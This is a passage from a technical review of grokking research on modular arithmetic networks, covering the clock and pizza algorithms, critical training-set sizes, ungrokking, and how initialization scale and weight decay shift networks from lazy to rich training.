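If s and t vary independently, the neurons receive mixtures of four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for each input number. Flattening the torus into the disc loses information. For example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but share a midpoint on the clock face.

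A circle cannot arise under this theorem because the theorem assumes that each neuron receives the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, which excludes a product of the two. The theorem therefore counts against clocks only if real networks with standard attention satisfy that assumption.

To test whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two reference models and examined the neurons of one frequency from each. In both the pizza and the clock models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. A simpler network that adds the two embeddings without attention gave the same result. In a network that concatenates the embeddings, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

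This is the strongest evidence against the 2023 interpretation, because it comes from the same network that was used as the example of a clock. If attention had done the multiplying at that frequency, the disc should not be there.

### How similar the architectures are

To compare many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron is most active. These peaks lie on the diagonal a = b when the phases are matched and are scattered over the whole table when the phases are independent. A neuron that responded only to a + b would be equally active for all pairs with the same sum, so its recorded peak would often be far from the diagonal too.

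The sample size is unclear. The main text describes 703 networks from four architectures, but two appendices state that there were 703 of each architecture, which would make 2,812 in total. The appendices are more explicit, and either number is large enough for the comparison.

The table gives the distances between the distributions of peaks, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The right-hand column uses the center of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

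| Networks compared | By peak | By center |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and adding | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Standard attention and adding | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Standard attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenating | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 |

These values come from the appendix. The main text gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the two attention settings and does not explain the difference. By either set of numbers, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to either network without attention.

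However, all the differences are statistically significant. Networks with standard attention are farther from the adding network than those with constant attention, and nearer to the concatenating one. Attention that can treat the two inputs differently should have this effect, so standard attention does seem to change the first step, though only slightly. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the standard-attention networks were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention ones.

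A topological test, which counts the holes in each cloud of points, gave a similar result. Across 100 networks per architecture and depth, the points in the first layer mostly formed a disc in the adding network and both transformers, and a torus in the concatenating network. In later layers, the clouds in all four architectures became closer to a circle, which is the shape of the answers.

### What survives of the 2023 measurements

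Zhong and colleagues classified networks by their outputs and gradients. They define a pizza by the dependence of its logits on the distance between a and b, rather than by the circuit that produces this dependence. Two networks that begin with the same disc can therefore be classified differently if their later steps differ. Yip and colleagues had already found constant-attention networks whose ReLU layer removes most of the distance dependence.

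Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the 2023 measures and found that the distance between the two attention settings was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They label the latter a very strong difference in their table, yet describe the two settings in the text as very close under all metrics. Both transformers were also far from the adding network on gradient symmetricity, at 1.27 for constant attention and 0.97 for standard attention. One likely reason is that a transformer's ReLU layer receives the second number's embedding directly as well as through attention, so even constant attention does not treat the inputs quite symmetrically.

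The measured differences between low and high attention rates therefore still hold, but their interpretation has changed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the two measures mainly detect whether a neuron's two waves differ in phase.

This would explain why networks that concatenate their inputs score high on distance irrelevance even though they have no attention. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, every such network that grokked scored above 0.97. Adding the pizza formula to a clock-type fit of the logits explained at most 0.0012 more of the variance, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza. The 2023 measure is therefore still useful for ruling out a pizza.

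Sager and colleagues also warn against relying on explained variance alone. The clock formula explains 81% of the variance of a perfect pizza, and vice versa. The 75% that the clock formula explained on the isolated circles of the original pizza model is therefore not evidence that the model was partly a clock.

One of the 2023 experiments is harder to reconcile with a single algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the clock reference model to one circle, its errors did not depend on the distance between a and b, whereas a pure disc should fail for nearly opposite numbers, as the pizza did. Attention may explain this discrepancy. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in standard-attention networks also carry a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Even a small wave in a + b could determine the answer near the center, where the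 disc contributes almost nothing, but they did not test this.

Their statement that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore too strong. Two heads in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed did multiply, each at its own frequency. A better summary is that standard attention adds some multiplication to a computation that otherwise starts like the pizza algorithm, and how much it adds may well depend on the training conditions.

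### The boundary depends on the classification

Neither 2025 paper repeated the sweep that produced the map, as both tested only attention rates of 0 and 1. At those two rates, McCracken and colleagues varied the ReLU layer from 512 to 16,384 neurons to see how well sine waves fit, but they did not compute the 2023 measures. The straight boundary between attention rate and width has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. If the phases drift gradually, or the share of multiplication grows slowly, the boundary marks a threshold on a continuous change, and a crossover is more likely than a phase transition. Measuring the phases and the wave in a + b at intermediate attention rates would show which description is right.

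Even with those measurements, the number of algorithms would depend on what counts as a difference. The same set of trained networks divides in several ways:

| Basis of classification | Classes | Condition that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Logits and gradients | Clock and pizza | Attention rate and width |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | Disc and torus | Adding or concatenating the inputs |
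| Number of frequencies | About p/2 and about log p | One-hot input with one hidden layer, or a trainable embedding or more layers |
| Overall strategy | Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | None |

The clock and pizza formulas describe two algorithms if an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate computations, because one multiplies and the other takes absolute values. But the networks named after them are much more alike than the formulas, and they share one algorithm if an algorithm is a strategy for the whole network. In that case, attention strength and width affect only how a network carries out the strategy.

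The literature has not settled on whether to call clock and pizza one algorithm or two. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) describes them as multiple solutions to one task but, in the same review of earlier work, credits the 2025 research with unifying them. Sager and colleagues make a finer distinction between an algorithm and a "circuit", their term for how a computation is spread over neurons. In their experiments, changing the learning rule changed the circuit but not the algorithm.

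Whether to count clock and pizza as one algorithm or two depends on what someone wants to predict. Their shared overall strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a transformer will use. But predicting which additions will fail after damage to its embedding requires knowing how its logits depend on the distance between the inputs, which differs between clock and pizza.

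## The fraction of data used for training: memorizing or generalizing

The clock and pizza algorithms both add every pair correctly, but a network trained on too few pairs learns neither. It fits its training examples and fails on the rest, as if it had memorized them. The same network learns a rule when it is trained on more pairs, with nothing else changed. Researchers disagree about what the extra examples do. They may provide enough information to determine the rule, or they may make memorization too inefficient or too slow to learn.

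### How few examples determine a rule

Liu and colleagues held the data fraction fixed (at 45 of 55 sums for addition) and classified their runs as comprehension, grokking, memorization or confusion. At that fraction, the outcome depended on how quickly the embeddings learned relative to the decoder, the layers that turn a pair of embeddings into an answer. When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings learned slowly, the network memorized the training data.

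The amount of data enters through a separate theory. In their small model, the network adds two embeddings and passes the sum to the decoder. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. Both have the answer 4, so if the decoder gives each answer at only one point, the embeddings must satisfy

$$E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3$$

Each equation of this kind constrains the embeddings. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 form 21 different sums if order is ignored. If a network trains on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3, these seven sums give four independent equations for the six embeddings, which force the embeddings to be evenly spaced on a line. (Liu and colleagues count eight sums because they list 2 + 4 twice.) The network will then get the withheld sum 2 + 2 right, because 2 + 2 lands on the same point as 0 + 4. It still can't answer 2 + 3, since no training sum equals 5.

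For addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the boundary is near a data fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 sums, because that is around where a random training set becomes likely to force the embeddings onto a line. For permutations of three objects, where the order of the two inputs matters, the boundary was at about 0.5.

The theory also explains why generalization slows near the threshold. It models the embeddings as following gradient descent on the average squared violation of the equations, so deviations from the line shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where λ is the slowest decay rate. This rate is zero if the equations leave the embeddings extra freedom, and on average it grows as data are added. The time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ, so it is infinite below the threshold and falls above it. Measured times followed this trend but did not match the predicted values exactly.

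The theory relies on a weak assumption, that the decoder gives each answer at only one point. A lookup table violates this assumption because it can give the same answer, such as 4, at two unrelated points. The theory therefore describes when there is enough data to determine the rule, but it doesn't explain why a network that could store every example separately would stop doing so.

### The rising cost of a lookup table

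Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason based on weight decay. They write the loss as

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for all the weights and α for the strength of weight decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower the first term by giving the correct answers larger logits. That takes larger weights, which raises the second term.

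Suppose that the network contains two circuits (internal mechanisms) that each produce the right training answers, one by memorizing and the other by generalizing. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces a given logit with a smaller weight norm (the overall size of the weights, ‖θ‖). Training can lower the total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other.

The memorizing circuit has to store each added example, so its norm must grow with the training set. The generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for an added example, so its norm can stay the same. With only a few examples, the memorizing circuit should have the smaller norm. The two norms therefore cross at some critical dataset size.

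Suppose, as an invented example, that producing a logit of 10 requires a squared norm of 1,200 for the rule and 0.8 per example for the lookup table. With 1,000 examples, the table requires 800, which is less than the rule. With 1,500, the two are equal. With 3,000, the table requires 2,400, so switching to the rule halves the penalty without reducing training accuracy. Doubling α doubles both penalties and leaves the crossing at 1,500 examples, provided that both penalties grow in the same way with the logit.

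A network groks only if the generalizing circuit is both more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths were trainable. When the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, the delay disappeared, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

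### Tests of the critical size

The main experiments used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that memorizing and generalizing networks needed to produce a given logit. They trained the memorizing networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. They trained the generalizing networks on large datasets and used those whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. The norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. It also varied considerably between seeds, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than generalizing ones.

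More surprisingly, the argument also implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so learning new ones cannot have overwritten the rule. The drop also came at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, as it should if the argument is correct.

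Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, accuracy rose late and only partway, reaching 83% in one case. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows such mixtures but does not require them.

The experiments also undermine the idea of a single critical size. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, or 16% of the table. Networks that had first learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. The result of training therefore depends on a network's starting weights as well as its data. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

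The measured threshold also depends on how long training runs. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw no generalization from ordinary training on 25% of the table or less for up to 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues sometimes trained for millions of steps. Because the number of steps needed to generalize grows extremely fast as the training set shrinks, a threshold measured with a fixed number of steps is likely to be higher than the dataset size at which the rule becomes more efficient than memorizing.

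### Memorizing and generalizing in one network

Varma and colleagues had no description of the memorizing circuit, so they defined it as whatever the trigonometric algorithm did not explain. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated memorizing from generalizing more directly by replacing some of the training labels with random answers. A network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, while its accuracy on new pairs shows whether it has also learned the rule.

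The main experiments used a network with 500 hidden neurons and a squaring activation on addition modulo 97. When trained without weight decay on half the addition table, with 35% of the training labels corrupted, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training labels and new pairs, so it had memorized the corrupted labels and also learned the addition rule.

Some neurons memorized the corrupted labels, and others carried out the addition. Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how closely its weights followed a single wave, and the scores formed two groups. When they removed neurons starting from the lowest score, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted labels but still added new pairs correctly. When they started from the highest score, it could no longer apply the addition rule but still reproduced the corrupted labels.

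They then varied the data fraction, the share of corrupted labels and the regularization, meaning weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). Six outcomes resulted:

| Outcome | Corrupted labels fitted | New pairs | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Nearly all | Correct | No regularization, enough data |
| Partial inversion | Some | Correct | Moderate regularization, or none with ample data |
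| Full inversion | None | Correct | Stronger regularization |
| Memorization | Nearly all | Wrong | Little data or very many corrupted labels |
| Forgetting | None | Wrong | Very strong weight decay |
| Confusion | Not all | Wrong | Very strong dropout |

"Inversion" means accuracy is higher on new pairs than on the training labels. In the example above, a weight decay of 15 lowered training accuracy to about 65%, because the network gave the true answers for the 35% of examples with corrupted labels. At a weight decay of 20, the network first generalized, then lost what it had learned as its weights shrank toward zero.

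Weight decay and dropout turned memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence. More data made the rule more robust to corruption under every form of regularization.

In the sweeps by Doshi and colleagues, stronger weight decay moved the boundary of memorization toward smaller data fractions. This seems to conflict with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, which implies that the critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Training length may explain the difference. Doshi and colleagues trained from random weights for 2,000 steps, so a setting that speeds up generalization also moves their boundary. The ungrokking runs started from a network that had already learned the rule and continued until accuracy settled.

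### How the threshold scales with the modulus

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derives the amount of data from the gradients of a two-layer network. Early in training, the output layer fits the data using random hidden neurons. The gradient that then reaches each hidden neuron pushes its weights w uphill on

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac12\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\rVert^2$$

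where X contains the inputs, $\tilde Y$ the labels with their average subtracted, and σ is the activation function. This quantity is large if the neuron's activity is strongly related to the answer. With the full addition table, an odd modulus and a squaring activation, its only peaks are waves of a single frequency, the same features that the clock and the pizza use.

Removing examples deforms this landscape. Tian proves that the peaks survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of randomly chosen examples is at least of the order of

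$$n \gtrsim d^2 M \log(M/\delta)$$

Here M is the number of elements and d is the dimension of the feature. For modular addition, M is the modulus and d is 1. The table has M² pairs, so the data fraction needed falls in proportion to (log M)/M. It should fall by a factor of about 3.6 as the modulus increases from 23 to 127. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it predicts the trend but not the fraction itself. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorization and generalization followed this trend for both prime and composite moduli.

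The answers in the training examples matter as well as the number of examples. If every example has the same answer, the best solution on this landscape is a memorizing one. With intermediate amounts of data, the landscape can have both memorizing and generalizing peaks, and other conditions such as the learning rate affect which one the network reaches. The landscape also offers an explanation of ungrokking that does not depend on comparing weight norms, because taking away data can remove the peak on which the network had settled.

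Tian's scaling is hard to reconcile with the finite-size study by Bi and colleagues, which located the transition at a data fraction of about 0.4 for primes from 53 to 397, a range over which (log M)/M falls by a factor of five. One study measured test accuracy and the other measured the concentration of the internal representation, so they may have located different boundaries. For now, the critical fraction from one set of experiments can't safely be applied to another modulus.

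Well above the threshold, the effect of data on speed is more regular. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations and fitted the number of steps to generalization as

$$T \propto D^{-2.04}$$

with D the data fraction and the other settings held fixed. Going from 30% to 60% of the table thus cuts the wait to about a quarter. The fit also suggests that data and weight decay can partly substitute for each other. However, a power law gives a finite time for every data fraction, so it has no critical size. Kataria's smallest fraction was 0.3, and the formula should not be extended much below it.

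### A race between two learning times

The efficiency argument compares how efficient two finished circuits are. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, instead compare how long a network takes to build each one. They trained small transformers on half of the modular division table and measured how long they took to generalize. They measured memorization time separately, using random labels that contained the same amount of information.

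Small networks generalized with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Memorizing would simply have taken them longer. Song and Ye found that the memorization time in epochs (passes through the training data) was roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.1 this gives 37 epochs, and at f = 0.5 about 3,100. More data for the same network means a larger f, and so much slower memorization.

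Grokking became consistent near the network size at which the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. From fits on primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no network size would grok in every run for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in every run. This is good evidence for the race, because the prediction lay outside the range of the fits.

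For the most part, the race explains whether memorization comes first, and the efficiency argument explains which circuit survives long training. Explaining ungrokking requires the efficiency argument, or something like Tian's landscape, because the network has already learned the rule when the training set is reduced.

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), transformers learned to fill in the score table for aligning two short DNA-like strings. They needed the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size, larger than the minimum sufficient to learn the task but smaller than the largest tested. When So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer, the networks took longer to memorize these bits as the dataset grew. This supports the premise that memorizing gets harder with more data, although the experiment measured time instead of weight norm.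 In three-digit multiplication, larger datasets did not slow learning, so the best dataset size depends on the task.

### Generalization without a falling weight norm

The largest gap in the efficiency account is that it relies on weight decay, yet the network in Power and colleagues' famous division run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would preserve the account, but they did not test this.

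Singh and colleagues trained a network on modulus 107 to match the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked modulus 113. The student generalized from 20% of the table, even without weight decay, and its weight norm rose throughout. This refutes the claim that generalization requires a falling norm. The critical size may still hold for ordinary training, because a teacher's probabilities carry more information than plain labels.

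Networks can also lose a rule they have learned while their training data stay the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports this after very long training without weight decay. The efficiency account predicts a collapse only when the dataset shrinks, but it assumes weight decay, so this result doesn't contradict it.

### Critical amounts of data in language models

A language model learns many rules at once. Varma and colleagues expect the circuits for these rules to differ widely in speed and efficiency, so a single critical dataset size is unlikely. But language models do show a broad shift from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), sample-specific information in a model first rises with dataset size, as the model fills its capacity, and then falls as more general knowledge replaces it. *Memorization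 and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar switch in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise.

Models can also generalize before they memorize, the reverse of the order in grokking. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), text diffusion models generalized first and began copying their training text after a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that, with a fixed amount of data, larger models in the Pythia family memorized faster and generalized more slowly. This would be expected from a race between memorizing and generalizing if the data fill a smaller share of a larger model's capacity.

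Whether a network keeps a particular rule may depend more on how often the data support it than on the total amount of data. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained language models with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether they continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she". On web text, one model got 94% of these cases right by step 925 but almost none by step 3,500, although its data had not changed. The more common "he" had displaced the rule. On simple children's stories, which support the rule much more often, it survived in all nine runs. The ratio of data to parameters affected how far the rule declined on web text but never whether it survived.

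The two collections differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories, changing "an" to "a" before vowels in a growing share of cases. Accuracy on the a/an rule fell from 96% to 67% when they changed half of the cases, and to zero when they changed all of them.

Li and Sreedhar inserted sentences supporting the pronoun rule into the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains it in the stories, but no run recovered the rule in a way that passed their controls. If only the current balance of evidence mattered, the rule should have returned. They had also committed in advance to the theory that a rule survives when its support outweighs the competing pattern, but both of the theory's predictions about how rules would rank were wrong.

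## Initialization scale and weight decay: lazy or rich training

The size of a network's initial weights can determine whether it generalizes at once, late or not at all, even when the training data stay the same. In lazy training, the initial weights are so large that the network can fit its training data by changing them only slightly, and its internal features stay almost as random as they were at the start. In rich training, the network reshapes its features to suit the task. Weight decay can move a network from lazy to rich training by gradually shrinking the large weights that make lazy training possible.

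### Fitting the data with fixed features

As long as the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, a simple approximation describes the network's output for an input x:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for x changes per unit change in each weight. In lazy training these gradients hardly change, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only determines how much each feature contributes to the output. The network is therefore a linear model in its weights, though it can still compute a nonlinear function of x.

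What a lazy network learns about new inputs depends on the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x')$$

which measures how much a training step on x′ also moves the output for x. A random kernel is poorly suited to modular addition. In a wide network that receives each number as a one-hot list, the initial kernel depends only on whether two pairs have the same first number or the same second number. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both give 2, but the kernel treats them as no more alike than 8 + 6 and 1 + 2. Fitting one therefore gives the network no particular help with the other.

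Large weights make training lazy because a smaller relative change in them is enough to produce a given change in the output. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ and the gradient by $\alpha^{L-1}$. Since the weights are also α times larger, the relative change required is only $1/\alpha^L$ as large. For a two-layer network with weights ten times their usual size, it is a hundredth of the usual change.

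Networks can also be made lazy without large initial weights. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) separated laziness from weight size by multiplying the network's output by a constant and leaving the initial weights alone. On handwritten digits, where large initial weights had produced grokking, a smaller constant removed the delay in generalization even though the initial weight norm was the same. The constant also controlled the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) summarizes the options as a ratio of initial weights to targets. Making the targets larger or the initial weights smaller lowers the ratio, and training is then rich from the start.

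Lazy training delays generalization only if the initial features are bad for the task. In the main example of Kumar and colleagues, the target is the square of one direction in a D-dimensional input. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a network that adapts its features needs roughly D. With 100 dimensions, a training set of 1,000 examples would fall between these two amounts (roughly 100 and 10,000), so a lazy network can fit the training set first and generalize only after its features have changed.

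They also varied how hard the task was for the initial kernel without changing the network. They ranked possible label patterns by how strongly the kernel represents them and trained on one pattern at a time. With the first pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized from the data available.

### How weight decay ends lazy training

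The first systematic study of initialization scale and grokking was *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues trained networks at many fixed weight norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped: high at small norms and close to zero above a certain point. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm $w_c$. A network that starts at a larger norm $w_0$ quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the norm exponentially, so the network reaches $w_c$ after a time of about

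$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

They tested this on networks that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When the initial weights were twice the standard size, the networks did not generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. When the initial weights were half the standard size, the networks generalized quickly at all three decay values. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

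Liu and colleagues had to change the usual training setup to delay generalization on ordinary tasks. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. For movie reviews, they used six times the standard initial weights. The network then overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, but it improved much less abruptly than in arithmetic. They argue that arithmetic differs because random embeddings of numbers require larger weights than orderly ones. With random embeddings, the later layers must classify about p² separate cases, compared with about p for orderly embeddings, so weights that suit random embeddings are too large for orderly ones.

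However, the weight norm can't be the whole explanation. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that scaling all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network doesn't change which classes it predicts, so the same classifiers are available at every norm. To change the classifier, training must change the direction of the weights as well as their size.

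Their theorem describes when this happens. Training starts from αθ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed set of weights and α is a large initialization scale. At first the weights are approximately

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\theta_0$$

where λ is the weight decay. The norm shrinks while the direction barely changes, so the network remains lazy even though its weights may have lost most of their size. This lasts as long as the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large. The factor falls to 1 at

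$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha$$

Slightly before this time, a classification network computes the maximum-margin solution for its initial kernel, which separates the training classes most widely using the fixed features. Slightly after it, the network approaches a maximum-margin solution in which the features can also change. In regression, the network moves from the smallest-norm kernel solution to a smallest-norm solution for the whole network. By this formula, raising α from 10 to 100 doubles the time before this change, and so does halving the weight decay.

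"Slightly" means any fixed percentage of the waiting time, and the result becomes exact only as α goes to infinity. The late solution satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the best one. The proof also assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Still, ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97 followed the same trends. A larger initialization scale delayed generalization, and stronger weight decay brought it forward until the decay was too strong for the network to fit its training data.

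A multiplication table shows how different the two solutions can be. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on 5% of the cells of a 97 × 97 table and tested it on the rest. The model builds the table from products of matrices that start as large multiples of the identity. Near this starting point, each cell depends almost entirely on its own weights, so the lazy solution fits the given cells and leaves the others at their initial value of 0. The late solution can recover the missing cells because it favors low-rank tables, and every row of a multiplication table is a multiple of a single row. The model fitted the given cells in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million.

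The late solution can generalize worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the early bias, with 32 training examples. The model first reached 100% test accuracy and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. Initialization scale and weight decay determine when a network moves from one solution to the other, but which of the two generalizes depends on the data.

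### The boundary between memorizing and grokking

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each gradient step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so the number of steps to generalization should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives this scaling from a more detailed account of what happens after the network fits the training data.

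Weight decay prevents an exact fit. For each independent direction j of the kernel, the fraction of the target that the network fails to fit is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda_j + D\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda_j$ is the strength of the kernel in that direction, λ is the weight decay in suitable units, and D is 2 for a network with one hidden layer. If Dλ = 1, the network misses 1% of the target in a direction of strength 99 and half of it in a direction of strength 1. The largest relative errors therefore remain where the current features are weakest. For modular addition, these errors can strengthen the kernel along the waves that the task requires, which improves the features. Weight decay works against this growth as well as making it possible. Above a critical decay, the kernel never becomes strong enough for the network to generalize.

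Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on 7,560 networks trained to add modulo 23, using 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. Each network trained for 24,000 steps. Those with a small product of learning rate and weight decay memorized the training data, and those with a larger product grokked. At still stronger decay, the networks lost their fit to the training data, and very large learning rates made training unstable.

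On logarithmic axes, the measured boundary between memorization and grokking had a slope of −1.17 at weak decay, while the theoretical curve had a slope of −0.90. A tenfold increase in decay therefore reduced the required learning rate about 15-fold, compared with 8-fold in the theory. The agreement is only moderate, even though Pracher and colleagues fitted four values in the curve to the same boundary and excluded a detached region at large step sizes. The fitted values also imply that the kernel has to grow by only 0.03% before the network generalizes. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat these values as effective quantities, not as measurements of the kernel. Every network had the same seed and the same training pairs, so the map doesn't show how much the boundary varies between runs.

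The 1/(ηλ) scaling held across the grokking region and in a grid of 1,890 transformers, which do not satisfy the theory's assumptions. However, Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with fixed features show the same scaling. The timing of generalization therefore cannot establish that features are changing.

A better test is to change the features directly. One experiment did this with 40 pairs of networks trained on addition modulo 97, with identical initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra training term that pulled its kernel toward that of a previously trained network. After that, both trained in the same way. The adjusted networks reached 50% accuracy on withheld pairs of numbers after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The adjustment may have affected more than the intended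 directions, but the result shows that early changes to the kernel can shorten a delay that ends thousands of steps later.

Features can also improve while the training loss stays nearly constant. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, starting from an enlarged first layer. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every run, while accuracy on withheld pairs rose from zero to above 90%. A separate output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only training pairs, reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were good enough well before the network's own output layer fully used them. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the result may not carry over to ordinary gradient descent.

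### How strongly weight decay affects the wait

Kataria's sweep gives exponents for width, learning rate and weight decay as well as for the data fraction. Of 384 planned runs, 356 finished and 297 of those generalized within 150,000 steps. In the runs that generalized, the number of steps followed

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}D^{-2.04}\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64}$$

where H is the width and D is now the data fraction. Doubling the weight decay cuts the wait by about 36%, doubling the learning rate cuts it by 29%, and doubling the width cuts it by 17%. The effects of learning rate and decay are both weaker than 1/(ηλ) would imply. Kataria used AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight, so a theory of plain gradient descent need not give the right exponents.

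The partial substitution between data and weight decay comes from a positive interaction in the same regression (+0.38), which means that stronger weight decay shortens the delay before generalization by less when there is more data. This result only concerns speed among runs that generalized, so it is not evidence that more data can replace weight decay in runs that would otherwise keep memorizing.

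Kataria also conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below a critical weight decay of about 1. Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1 or more generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But some networks did leave the memorizing solution at 0.1, so it isn't always stable below the proposed threshold, and many of the runs that failed might have generalized with more training steps.

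Longer runs support the second explanation. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with three seeds at each strength of weight decay. The table shows the average number of steps before accuracy on withheld additions reached 90%.

| Weight decay | Steps to generalize | Steps × weight decay |
|---|---|---|
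| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | Did not generalize | – |

As weight decay falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the product of the decay and the wait before generalization rises by only about a fifth, so the wait is close to inversely proportional to the decay. When Xu added a third task, x² + y², two of the three networks at a decay of 0.1 needed more than 150,000 steps to generalize on addition, and both would have counted as failures under Kataria's limit.

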